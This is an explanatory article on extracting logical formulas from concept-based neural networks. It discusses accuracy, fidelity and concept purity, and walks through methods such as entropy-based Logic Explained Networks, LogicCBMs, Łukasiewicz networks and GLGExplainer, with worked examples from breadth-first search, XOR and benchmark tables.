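# Extracting logical formulas from learned concepts and checking them against the underlying algorithm

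## Concepts, formulas and the claim to be tested

Rule extraction means deriving logical rules from a trained neural network, so that people have something easier to read and check than its numerical weights. One branch works with concepts, which are named yes/no properties of an input, such as "this bird has black wings" or "this node has a visited neighbour". A formula combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT to give an output. Anyone can apply such a formula to new cases and count how often it gives the right answer, which is an advantage over a heat map or a ranking of important features. It is less obvious what a high count establishes about the network or about the process that produced the data.

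*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method for extracting rules from such networks to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, then work declined until interpretability became a pressing subject again. A 1995 classification of these methods already listed accuracy (agreement with the true answers) and fidelity (agreement with the network) as separate qualities of a set of rules. Most of the methods assume discrete inputs, which suits a table of patient data but not the pixels of a photograph. Concept bottleneck models offer a way around this. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which a network first predicts a set of concepts chosen by people, then predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. Versions from 2009, for faces and animals,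 had lost ground to networks that go straight from input to answer. The 2020 models came close to the accuracy of such networks on bird photographs and matched it on knee x-rays. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveys the datasets in use, drawing on 123 papers published since 2020.

### From input to output

One example is breadth-first search, a standard procedure for exploring a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. The search starts by marking one node as visited. At each step it marks every node that has a visited neighbour, and it stops when no unvisited node has one. In *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning*, Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) trained networks to imitate this procedure step by step. They chose two concepts for each node: *visited* (the search has already reached this node) and *visited neighbour*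 (the search has already reached a node next to it).

The raw input consists of the edges of the graph and a mark on each node that the search has reached. For each node at each step, the concept extractor, which is the first part of the network, turns this input into two numbers between 0 and 1, one for each concept. *Visited* is easy to compute from the node's own mark, but *visited neighbour* is harder because the extractor has to gather information along the edges. The output head, which is the second part, takes the two numbers and outputs whether the node counts as visited after the step. If *x* is the input, *g* the extractor and *f* the head, the whole network computes *f*(*g*(*x*)).

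The head receives only the concept values. If it had a second channel to the input, a formula over concepts could leave out part of what determines the output. The formula can still differ from the head in a smaller way, because the head works on numbers and the formula works on true and false. The usual remedy is to round at 0.5, so that 0.2 counts as false and 0.7 as true, but the formula then treats 0.7 and 0.99 as the same value even though the head can respond to them differently.

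Training such a network requires data with the true concept values as well as the final label. Koh and colleagues compared training the head on the true concept values, training it on the predictions of an already trained extractor, and training both parts together with a weight that sets how much concept errors count relative to output errors. Joint training lets the concept values shift where that improves the output. Georgiev and colleagues trained jointly on the sum of the errors for concepts, outputs and stopping.

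### Truth tables and disjunctive normal form

Two concepts can combine in four ways, and *k* concepts in 2^*k* ways. A truth table lists these concept combinations with the output that belongs to each. Write V for *visited* and N for *visited neighbour*. The rule of breadth-first search for a single node then has this table:

| V | N | Visited after the step |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | false |
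| false | true | true |
| true | false | true |
| true | true | true |

To turn the table into a formula, take each row with the output "true", write it as an AND of concepts and negated concepts, and join the results with OR. This gives (¬V ∧ N) ∨ (V ∧ ¬N) ∨ (V ∧ N), where ¬ stands for NOT, ∧ for AND and ∨ for OR. An OR of ANDs like this is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). It simplifies to V ∨ N, which means that a node counts as visited after the step if the search had already reached it or one of its neighbours.

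The recipe works for every truth table, so any yes/no function of a set of concepts has a formula. But the table can be too large to fill. Two concepts need four rows, while the 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used would need about 5 × 10^33, and their dataset has 11,788 photographs. In practice, researchers use an empirical truth table, which contains only the combinations that occur in the data.

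Some combinations are missing because they are unreachable, meaning that no possible input can produce them, and others only because they are rare. The combination in the third row above is a rare one. In a search of a connected graph without self-edges, a visited node lacks a visited neighbour only once, at the starting node before the first step, because every later node joins the search through a neighbour that stays visited. The shorter formula N is therefore wrong only about the starting node. Georgiev and colleagues gave each node an edge to itself, so that a visited node counts as its own visited neighbour. This makes the third row unreachable and N fully correct.

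### Four scores that can disagree

Four scores describe how well such a network and its formula perform:

- Model accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the correct label.
- Concept accuracy is the share of predicted concept values that match the true ones.
- Formula accuracy is the share of cases in which the formula, applied to the predicted concepts, gives the correct label.
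- Fidelity is the share of cases in which the formula and the network give the same output, right or wrong.

The invented table below covers ten nodes from several graphs without self-edges, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The correct rule is V ∨ N. The output head computes exactly V ∨ N on the concept values it receives, but the extractor makes some mistakes. Suppose an analyst has extracted the formula N.

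| Case | True V, N | Predicted V, N | Correct label | Network | Formula N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

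The network is wrong in cases 9 and 10, so model accuracy is 80%. The extractor gets 3 of 20 concept values wrong (the V of cases 7, 9 and 10), so concept accuracy is 85%. The formula is wrong only in case 8, the starting node, so formula accuracy is 90%. It differs from the network in cases 8, 9 and 10, so fidelity is 70%.

Replacing N with V ∨ N, the rule that both the search and the head follow, raises fidelity to 100% but lowers formula accuracy to 80%. The wrong formula scores higher on accuracy because the extractor's damaging mistakes all concern V, which N leaves out. On the true concept values, V ∨ N does better, with ten correct cases to N's nine. Its accuracy on the extracted values has to equal the network's 80%, because a formula that always agrees with its network makes the same errors. *NN2Rules* (2022) reports this match in accuracy for a method whose complete rule lists reproduce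 a network exactly.

Concept errors can also make a correct formula give wrong results often, even when concept accuracy is high. Skirzyński and colleagues built a test in which a Sudoku board is valid if all 27 concepts hold, one for each row, column and block. If the extractor errs on each concept independently with probability ε, the correct formula rejects a valid board with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^27. At 99% concept accuracy, this probability is about 24%.

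Fidelity cannot fall below model accuracy plus formula accuracy minus 100%, because a formula and a network can disagree only in a case where at least one of them is wrong. The invented table is exactly at this limit (80 + 90 − 100 = 70). If both accuracies are 99%, fidelity on the same cases is at least 98%. Georgiev and colleagues report the three accuracies but not fidelity. Where those accuracies are high, the formula and network must agree on most of the test data, but they may still disagree on concept combinations that the test data lack.

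The missing score would be more informative on harder data. In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) predicted from hospital records whether intensive-care patients would survive 28 days. One of their network types reached a model accuracy of 77.2%, but its formulas agreed with it in only 51.6% of cases. Another reached 80.0%, with a fidelity of 88.4%. Their figures for formula accuracy, which they call explanation accuracy, need more careful reading. A decision tree predicts by its own rules and so has a fidelity of 100%, yet they list its model accuracy as about 78% and its explanation accuracy as about 69%. Under the definitions above, these two figures would have to be equal. The reported model and explanation accuracies therefore cannot be the same measure taken over the same cases, and the difference between them is a poor estimate of the accuracy lost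 in going from network to formula.

### The inference and its three readings

Georgiev and colleagues justify measuring formula accuracy by arguing that if it and concept accuracy are both high, "the formulas are likely to be representing the underlying algorithm (or data) accurately". This reasoning has some force, since high concept accuracy suggests that the names in the formula fit the values behind them, and high formula accuracy suggests that the formula combines those values properly. They also hedge the claim with "likely" and "(or data)". Leandro (2026) goes further in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, describing a formula with 97.2% accuracy on a standard test problem as correctly capturing the true rule. But a formula identical to the rule would reproduce every label the rule had generated. A score of 97.2% therefore means that the labels contain noise or that the formula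 differs from the rule, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The phrase "underlying algorithm" is the larger problem, because it can refer to different things. Georgiev and colleagues write in one place about deriving the rules of classical algorithms, and in another about summarising the heuristics the network has learned. A formula that correctly describes one of these may be wrong about the other.

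The **reference algorithm** is the known procedure that generated the training labels, here breadth-first search. To test a formula against it, one applies the formula to every reachable combination of true concept values and compares the results with the procedure's output. This comparison does not involve the network. As a side check, Georgiev and colleagues fitted decision trees directly to the true concepts and labels, and found that the trees followed the logic of the algorithms. That is evidence about the data and the choice of concepts, and they could have obtained it without training a network. A formula for a single output also does not specify a whole algorithm. Breadth-first search needs a second rule, to continue as long as some unvisited node has a visited neighbour, and an order in which to apply the two rules. Outside such experiments, the reference algorithm is usually unknown,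 or there may be none that the chosen concepts can express, which is why Skirzyński and colleagues generate their datasets from a rule of their own.

When the claim is about the function that the output head computes, the relevant score is fidelity, which doesn't require correct labels. Since the head takes only the concept values as input, an analyst can feed it combinations that never occurred in the data and record its outputs. For breadth-first search, that means testing four combinations, plus some intermediate values such as 0.6. A formula that passes may still misdescribe the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which is highly correlated with the severity of arthritis but doesn't cause it. A head can use swelling effectively, and a formula that mentions swelling would then describe the head correctly but should not be read as an account of the disease.

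**The computation of the whole network.** This reading includes the extractor, so the claim is that the network goes from raw input to output through properties that match their names. In the invented table, V ∨ N describes the head perfectly, but the network as a whole does not perform breadth-first search, since it marks two nodes that the search cannot reach at that step. Concept accuracy is relevant to this claim, but only for inputs like those in the test set. Koh and colleagues warn that a skewed validation set can give high concept accuracy to a model that relies on spurious correlations. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) traced learned concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Agreement in outputs cannot rule this out, because two networks can return the same answers by different routes. The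 rule-extraction literature uses the term internal fidelity for whether an explanation matches a model's inner workings as well as its answers, and *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls it notably hard to assess. More direct evidence comes from changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the formula predicts.

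## How a formula is read off a trained network

In a formula taken straight from a truth table, every AND-term includes every concept. For the bird photographs, each term would have a hundred or so entries, and few people would accept that as an explanation. An extraction method therefore has to find the few concepts that an output depends on before writing the formula. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) makes this selection part of training, using a special first layer in the output head and a penalty for relying on many concepts.

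### Selecting concepts during training

Each output class has its own copy of this entropy layer, so the formula for one bird species can use different attributes from the formula for another. For a single class, let w_jh be the weight from concept j to neuron h of the layer. The relevance of concept j is the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights (their L1 norm):

γ_j = Σ_h |w_jh|

A softmax function converts these sums into shares that add up to 1:

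α_j = exp(γ_j / τ) / Σ_l exp(γ_l / τ)

The user sets the temperature τ. At a high temperature all concepts get nearly equal shares, and at a low one almost everything goes to the concept with the largest γ. With many concepts the shares become very small, so the layer divides each of them by the largest:

s_j = α_j / max_l α_l

The leading concept now has a score of exactly 1. The layer multiplies every concept value c_j by its score and then applies its weights and biases as usual, with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry:

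h = W(s ⊙ c) + b

A concept with a score near 0 reaches the rest of the network as roughly 0, whatever its value.

The softmax denominator cancels in the division, which leaves s_j = exp((γ_j − γ_max) / τ). A concept's score therefore depends only on how far its relevance falls below the highest relevance. At a temperature of 0.7, three concepts with relevances of 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0 have scores of 1, 0.87 and 0.06.

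Training minimises the prediction error L plus a penalty on the entropy H of the shares, summed over the classes i:

loss = L(f, y) + λ Σ_i H(α^i), where H(α) = −Σ_j α_j log α_j

Entropy is zero when one concept has the entire share and largest when all concepts have equal shares. The factor λ sets how strongly training favors a shorter list of concepts over accuracy. Barbiero and colleagues used values between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³.

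### From scores to a formula

After training, the procedure passes a set of examples through the network and rounds the concept values, the output and the scores at 0.5. It keeps only the concepts with a score of at least 0.5, which are those whose relevance lies within τ ln 2 (about 0.69τ) of the leader's. In the example above, the concept with relevance 1.0 drops out. The rounded values of the remaining concepts and the rounded output form the empirical truth table. The formula then takes shape in four steps:

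1. Write each row with a positive output as an AND-term.
2. Count the examples behind each term, which is its support, and rank the terms by it.
3. Start with the most common term and join the next ones with OR for as long as the formula's accuracy on a validation set improves.
4. Simplify the result with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm.

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, from the 1950s, merges pairs of terms that differ only in whether one concept is negated. For instance, (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) becomes nose. It repeats this until no more pairs can be merged, then picks a smallest set of terms that still covers every positive row. The short formula gives the same result as the long one for every combination of concepts, so this step does not reduce accuracy.

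The earlier steps do involve approximation. A concept with a score of 0.4 disappears from the formula but still reaches the network at 40% of its strength. Two examples can then share a row in the table but have different outputs, so no formula over the remaining concepts can match both. Rounding the concept values has a similar effect. The formula is also false for every combination of concept values that none of its terms covers, including every combination missing from the data.

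The stopping rule in step 3 measures accuracy against the correct labels, not agreement with the network. If the network makes a systematic mistake on some rare combination, the term for that combination describes the network correctly but lowers the formula's accuracy, so the procedure leaves it out. It can also leave out a correct term that the validation set doesn't test. In breadth-first search without self-edges, for example, only starting nodes need the term V ∧ ¬N, so adding it brings no improvement if the validation set contains none of them. The formula therefore partly describes the output head and is partly a rule fitted to the data. Ciravegna and colleagues favour frequent terms to avoid "explanation overfitting", in which a formula fills up with terms for outliers.

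### XOR with irrelevant inputs

The exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs is true when exactly one of them is true. Barbiero and colleagues print a short program that trains an entropy network on this function with 101 extra inputs, all of them always 0:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ to x₁₀₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | all 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | all 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | all 0 | 0 |

Suppose training succeeds and only x₁ and x₂ keep a score of at least 0.5. The 101 other columns disappear, and the two positive rows give the terms ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ and x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, each with a support of one example. The program uses the same four examples for validation. The term ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ alone gives the right answer on three of them, and adding x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ raises this to four, so the procedure keeps both:

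(¬x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂)

The two terms differ in both concepts, so Quine–McCluskey finds nothing to merge.

If all 103 columns had stayed, each term would contain 101 more negations, starting with ¬x₃. The longer formula would also be correct on all four examples, but simplification could not shorten it, because the rows with x₃ = 1 never occur and the formula treats them as false. The useless concepts must therefore be removed before the table is built. The prediction error does not help identify them, since an input that is always 0 contributes nothing to the output, whatever its weights. Unless such an input happens to have the largest relevance, only the penalty and the optimiser's general shrinking of weights can reduce its score.

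### Why an entropy penalty instead of L1

The usual way to make a network ignore inputs is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. Barbiero and colleagues compared it with an entropy penalty on a toy dataset of eight rows and four concepts. The target y was the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and the target z was the OR of x₃ and x₄. When they trained the entropy layer with the L1 penalty, x₃ kept a score of about 0.99 for y, although x₁ and x₂ determine y completely. With the entropy penalty, the layer dropped the redundant concepts and the extracted formulas matched the true ones.

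An L1 penalty depends on the total amount of weight but not on how the network spreads it. A relevance of 4 on one concept gets the same L1 penalty as a relevance of 2 on each of two concepts. The entropy penalty distinguishes these cases. At a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.09 for the concentrated version and 0.69 for the even split.

The gradients show the same difference. The L1 penalty lowers the relevance of all concepts at the same rate. Since the scores depend only on the gaps between relevances, the L1 penalty alone doesn't change them until some weights reach zero. A small gradient step that reduces the entropy penalty changes γ_j in proportion to α_j(log α_j + H). This change is positive when α_j is above e^(−H) and negative when it is below, so the entropy penalty widens the gaps.

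The toy data can also lead the network to use x₃. In the eight rows, y is 0 whenever x₃ is 1, although Barbiero and colleagues call such features uncorrelated with the target. x₃ is therefore a weak clue to y, but it adds nothing once x₁ and x₂ are known. Under an L1 penalty, the network can use this clue with little increase in the penalty. The entropy penalty discourages such redundancy. When two concepts carry the same information, however, it favours keeping one of them, and which one is kept may depend on the starting weights.

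### Logic Explained Networks and decision trees

The entropy layer is one way to keep formulas short. Ciravegna and colleagues describe a general family, Logic Explained Networks, which take concepts as input, limit how many of them affect the output, and yield formulas through an empirical truth table. These networks can classify directly or learn to imitate another classifier. In the second case, the formula describes the imitator, which may not fully match the original. The family includes three designs that differ mainly in what they prune.

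In the ψ network, the oldest design, every neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and an L1 penalty applies to every layer. Halfway through training, the method prunes each neuron's incoming connections, typically leaving between two and nine. Each neuron then has a small truth table and its own formula, and substituting the formulas into one another gives the formula for the output. For XOR, one hidden neuron can learn ¬x₁ ∧ x₂, another x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, and the output neuron their OR. Every part of the network is readable, but this pruning leaves it with little capacity to learn, and Ciravegna and colleagues themselves describe its explanations as mediocre.

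Pruning the μ network removes only input concepts. The method computes the size of each concept's outgoing weights, divides it by the largest such size, removes every concept below 0.5 and continues training. The hidden neurons no longer have formulas, but a removed concept has no influence on the output, which the entropy layer does not guarantee.

The method leaves a ReLU network intact, which preserves its accuracy. Each hidden neuron outputs either zero or its own positive input, so for any one example the active part of the network reduces to a single weighted sum of the concepts. The method ranks the concepts by their weights in that sum and writes an AND-term for that example. Two examples of the same class can therefore produce terms with quite different concepts.

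A decision tree replaces the output head with a series of tests on the concept values. Each path that ends in a positive prediction is an AND-term, and joining these paths with OR gives a formula that matches the tree exactly but doesn't describe any network. The tests can compare a concept's value with any threshold, not just check whether the concept is present. On images of handwritten digits, a tree that Barbiero and colleagues fitted tested whether the predicted value for "nine" was below 0.00002, a distinction that rounding at 0.5 would hide.

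### The evaluation on four datasets

Barbiero and colleagues compared entropy networks with ψ networks, decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, which select a short ordered list from rules mined in the data. They used five-fold cross-validation, meaning that they trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, five times over. The tasks were:

- **MIMIC-II:** predict whether an intensive-care patient recovers, from 90 yes/no features.
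- **V-Dem:** predict whether a country is an electoral democracy. One network computes 82 indices, such as freedom of expression, from 483 detailed indicators, and the formula covers the step from the indices to the answer. The data span 202 countries from 1789 to 2020.
- **MNIST parity:** predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, with the ten digits as concepts.
- **CUB:** identify one of 200 bird species from 108 attributes. Individual photographs had noisy attribute labels, so the researchers derived cleaner ones from the whole species.

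In the table, length is roughly the number of times a formula mentions a concept, and consistency is how often the same concepts appear in the formulas from different folds. Trees and rule lists are already made of rules, so fidelity does not apply to them.

| Dataset | Method | Formula F1 (%) | Fidelity (%) | Length | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | Entropy network | 66.93 | 79.11 | 3.5 | 28.75 |
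| | ψ network | 49.51 | 51.63 | 20.6 | 27.62 |
| | Decision tree | 69.15 | – | 66.6 | 40.49 |
| | Rule list | 70.59 | – | 57.7 | 30.48 |
| V-Dem | Entropy network | 89.88 | 90.90 | 3.1 | 46.25 |
| | ψ network | 67.08 | 69.67 | 5.4 | 38.00 |
| | Decision tree | 85.45 | – | 30.2 | 72.00 |
| | Rule list | 91.21 | – | 145.7 | 73.33 |
| MNIST parity | Entropy network | 99.62 | 99.63 | 50.0 | 100.00 |
| | ψ network | 65.64 | 65.68 | 96.9 | 96.00 |
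| | Decision tree | 99.74 | – | 47.5 | 41.67 |
| | Rule list | 99.79 | – | 1352.3 | 100.00 |
| CUB | Entropy network | 95.24 | 99.86 | 3.7 | 35.52 |
| | ψ network | 76.10 | 77.34 | 16.0 | 41.43 |
| | Decision tree | 89.36 | – | 45.9 | 21.47 |
| | Rule list | 96.02 | – | 8.9 | 42.86 |

The column of F1 scores explains why a decision tree in the previous section had a higher model accuracy than explanation accuracy on the hospital data. The two figures are on different scales, because Barbiero and colleagues compute explanation accuracy as the F1 score averaged over the classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the cases selected by a formula that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class's cases that the formula selects). When a formula does well on the larger class and badly on the smaller one, plain accuracy can stay high while average F1 drops.

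The entropy network did well by the standards of 2021. The network itself was 94.5% accurate on V-Dem and 93.0% on the bird data, within 0.2 points of an ordinary neural network, while the trees reached 85.6% and 81.6%. Its formulas scored slightly below the rule lists on every dataset but were much shorter. Training the network and extracting its formulas took under three minutes on the bird data, compared with about three days for the rule lists. The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers tuned their own network for both model and explanation accuracy but left the rule lists at their default settings, since tuning them required too much computation. They also limited the height of the trees to keep the trees' rules at a comparable length.

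The extracted formulas also show what short rules leave out. For the hospital data, one fold gave these two:

- recover ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬cancer
- not recover ↔ cancer ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal intravenous fluids on day one)

The method extracts a formula for each class separately and doesn't ensure that every patient satisfies exactly one. A younger patient with liver disease but no cancer satisfies neither formula, and an old patient with none of the three illnesses and an abnormal fluid volume satisfies both. Someone who wants to use the formulas as a classifier has to add a rule for such cases.

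For the digits, the formula for "odd" has five terms, each with one digit true and the other nine false, so its length is 50. On any image with exactly one digit, one ∨ three ∨ five ∨ seven ∨ nine gives the same answers with a length of 5. Quine–McCluskey does not find this shorter formula because the procedure treats combinations such as "one and two" as false rather than irrelevant. The perfect consistency on this dataset also means little, since every formula mentions all ten concepts.

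On the bird data, fidelity was 99.86% but consistency was only 35.52%. Both are possible because fidelity compares a formula only with the network it came from. Training on a different four fifths of the photographs gives another network, whose formula may identify the same species by different attributes. With 108 attributes, there are often many short formulas that could do so. The one for the rhinoceros auklet used only medium size and buff legs. The entropy penalty favours a small set of attributes, but not necessarily the same set in each training run. Consistency was low for the other methods too, which suggests that redundancy among the attributes is at least part of the cause. Near-perfect fidelity is therefore evidence that a formula describes one trained head, but not that its attributes are the ones that define the species.

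The 99.86% figure needs care because the published definition does not specify how to average agreement over 200 species. If the figure is an average of yes/no agreement for each species separately, a formula that is never true would agree with an accurate network in about 99.5% of cases, because each species makes up about 0.5% of the photographs. The table of fidelity results is also labelled "out-of-distribution", although the protocol describes test folds from the same datasets.

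### Output heads made of logic operations

More recent designs try to avoid the translation step by building the output head from logic operations. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) places a layer of logic neurons between the concepts and the final weighted sum. Each neuron receives two concepts, a and b, and computes all 16 possible yes/no functions of them in a form that also works for values between 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. The neuron learns a weight for each function, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs the largest weighted result. The formulas are smooth in a and b, so ordinary training can adjust all of this.

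An analyst reads such a neuron by finding the function with the largest weight. This doesn't require building a truth table from data, and each function defines an output for all four combinations of its inputs, including any that don't appear in the data. XOR is also available as a single operation, whereas in disjunctive normal form the XOR of *n* concepts needs 2^(*n*−1) terms, or 512 for ten concepts.

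The reading is exact only when one function holds nearly all the weight. For example, a neuron might have a weight of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR. If both inputs are 1, AND gives the largest result (0.6). If only one input is 1, AND gives 0 and the neuron outputs 0.4 from OR, so no single gate describes it. The step from the logic neurons to the class is a weighted sum rather than a formula, with 250 neurons for the birds. Vemuri and colleagues call this sum a logic formula, but an analyst who wants a yes/no rule for a species would still have to extract one.

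On photographs, the added layer improved accuracy over an ordinary concept bottleneck with a weighted sum, from 75.2% to 81.1% on the bird dataset CUB, from 88.8% to 90.0% on a dataset of 50 animal classes, and from 55.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals. When the layer could use only AND, OR, constants, single concepts and their negations, accuracy on CUB fell to 63.3%. Random pairs of concepts did as well as learned ones. But CUB's 312 attributes form 48,516 pairs and the layer covers 250, so the gates in a trained model partly reflect which pairs were randomly drawn. Stacking layers to combine more than two concepts lowered accuracy on CUB to 77.6% with two layers and 58.8% with three. Those versions also had fewer neurons per layer, so depth may not be the only cause.

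The tests with known rules went better. The model recovered the XOR of two and of three inputs, and it recovered the rules behind synthetic images of spheres, cones and other shapes with no errors in two runs. A 2023 design that writes its rules with AND, OR and NOT made errors of 0.4% to 1.7% on the same images. These tests show that training can find the right gate when it is among the options, but they favoured the logic layer. XOR was one of its options, the training data for the two XOR tasks were complete truth tables, and in the image test the logic neurons were themselves the output, with no weighted sum on top.

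Vemuri and colleagues also trained their logic head and a ψ network on the birds' true attribute labels instead of predicted ones. The logic head reached 64% accuracy and the ψ network 51%. Oddly, the logic head did worse with true concepts than the full model did with predicted ones (81.1%). When they increased the weight of concept errors in training from 0.01 to 0.1, the full model's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 47.2%. Both results suggest that the predicted values carry information about the species that the attribute names don't cover. If so, even a perfectly legible gate can mislead a reader.

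### Neurons that are exactly logical

Leandro removes the final weighted sum as well. In a Łukasiewicz network, named after the logician who extended logic to degrees of truth, every neuron adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. If all weights are −1, 0 or 1 and the bias has the right value, the neuron is exactly an AND or an OR. With this cut-off, x + y − 1 is AND, x + y is OR, and 1 − x is NOT. In general, a neuron with *p* weights of 1 and *n* weights of −1 is the AND of its inputs if the bias is 1 − *p*, and the OR if the bias is *n*. In both cases, the inputs with weight −1 are negated.

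XOR on yes/no inputs needs three such neurons. One computes x₂ − x₁, which is ¬x₁ ∧ x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, which is x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, and the output neuron adds the two. The formula comes directly from the weights, without a dataset, a threshold or a choice of terms. It also holds for intermediate values such as 0.6. If every neuron has this form, fidelity is 100% by construction.

Whole-number weights alone do not guarantee that form. The neuron x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1 is true when at least two of its three inputs are true, which is neither an AND nor an OR. Leandro handles such cases by splitting the neuron into a chain of two-input neurons and keeping the split that comes closest to the original. Here the candidates have the shape (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ x₃ or (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃, and each is wrong on one of the eight input combinations. A truth table would give the exact formula, (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧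 x₃).

Getting the weights to whole numbers is the expensive part, because training normally moves them in small steps. Leandro compares three approaches:

- A second-order optimiser looks for a good solution that happens to lie near whole numbers. On one of six datasets it never reached whole-number weights in ten attempts, but on another, MONK-3, it produced the only formula in these experiments that Leandro counts as readable without any splitting.
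- Straight-through estimation uses rounded weights to compute outputs and adjusts unrounded copies behind them. It always ends with whole numbers, but usually with neurons that need splitting.
- A penalty that is zero only at −1, 0 and 1 pulls the weights towards those values. It also always succeeds in this respect, but on most datasets the network collapsed to giving the same answer for every case.

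Shortcut connections, which pass a layer's input around the layer and combine it with the output, helped the second-order optimiser. On the heart-disease data, it reached whole-number weights in nine of ten attempts with shortcuts and in none without them.

The accuracies are low. The best average on heart disease was 60.7%, and about 60% of the test patients were healthy, so predicting "healthy" for everyone would do about as well. Leandro presents a five-feature heart-disease formula with 85% accuracy, from a run with the whole-number penalty. His results table lists that method at 60.0% with no variation over ten runs, so either the 85% run was not one of those ten or one of the figures is wrong. In a test on two known formulas, the second-order optimiser exactly recovered one in one of ten attempts and the other in five of ten.

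The formula with 97.2% accuracy from the previous section comes from this work. The task, MONK-3, is an artificial problem about robots, and the formula amounts to "the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal". The rule that the problem's designers published in 1991 also includes any robot that has a green jacket and holds a sword. The formula describes the network exactly, but it misses the octagonal robots with a green jacket and a sword, which are 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8%. Leandro attributes this 2.8% to noise in the labels, but in the published problem only the training labels are noisy.

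## Formulas over concepts discovered after training

The methods described so far start from concepts that people chose and labelled. For most trained networks nobody has done this, so an analyst who wants a formula must also find the concepts. Much of the work on this problem concerns graph neural networks, which can classify whole graphs such as molecules. Each node starts with a list of features, for instance its chemical element. In every layer, each node receives messages from its neighbours and updates its own vector. After the last layer, the network combines the node vectors, often by adding or averaging them, and predicts a class from the result. The natural concepts are pieces of a graph, such as a nitro group in a molecule, but a graph with *n* nodes can have up to 2^*n* pieces.

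### Clustering explanations into concepts

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, narrow the search by starting from explanations of single predictions. Their method, GLGExplainer, has four steps:

1. An existing tool, PGExplainer, scores how much each edge of a graph matters for the network's prediction. GLGExplainer keeps the edges above a threshold, and the connected pieces that remain are the local explanations.
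2. A small second graph network turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers.
3. The method places a fixed number of learned points, called prototypes, among these vectors and assigns each piece to the nearest one. Each prototype thus defines a cluster of pieces, and each cluster becomes a concept.
4. A graph has a concept if at least one of its pieces belongs to that cluster. An entropy network learns to reproduce the original network's predictions from these concepts, and its truth table gives the formulas.

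Steps 2 to 4 train together. Two extra loss terms pull every prototype towards at least one piece and every piece towards at least one prototype. The method rounds the cluster assignments to 0 or 1 before they reach the entropy network, so rounding adds no error when the truth table is built. Azzolin and colleagues report that this more than doubled the fidelity of the formulas.

The GLGExplainer paper introduces a dataset, BAMultiShapes, built around a known rule. It has 1,000 random graphs, each with some selection of a house, a grid and a wheel attached. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of these shapes and to class 0 otherwise. The extracted formula for class 1 came close to this rule but also covered graphs with all three shapes. The error came from the network, which misclassified every training graph with all three. A formula fitted to the correct labels would probably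 not have covered these graphs, so this is good evidence that GLGExplainer captured the network's behaviour and not just the rule behind the data.

However, part of the logic that the formula was meant to express is hidden inside one of its concepts. One of the six clusters collects pieces that contain at least two shapes, which occur only in class 1. This concept is one of the formula's nine terms by itself and appears in three others. For the published explanation, Azzolin and colleagues rewrote the concept by hand as an AND of the shapes it contains.

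### Fidelity, accuracy and concept purity

Discovered concepts have no true values to compare with, so concept accuracy is not available. Azzolin and colleagues use concept purity instead. They label each piece by the known shape or chemical group it matches, or as "Others" if it matches none. The purity of a cluster *C* is then

purity(*C*) = (number of pieces in *C* with the most common label) / (number of pieces in *C*)

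A cluster of eight houses and two grids has a purity of 80%. The table gives average test results for BAMultiShapes and two real datasets. Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules, and the task is to predict whether each causes mutations. The hospital dataset contains 1,760 small networks of face-to-face contacts, and the task is to predict whether the person at the centre of each is a doctor or a nurse.

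| Dataset | Network accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Formula accuracy (%) | Concept purity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 99 | 96 | 96 | 87 |
| Mutagenicity | 86 | 81 | 79 | 100 |
| Hospital contacts | 86 | 85 | 85 | 78 |

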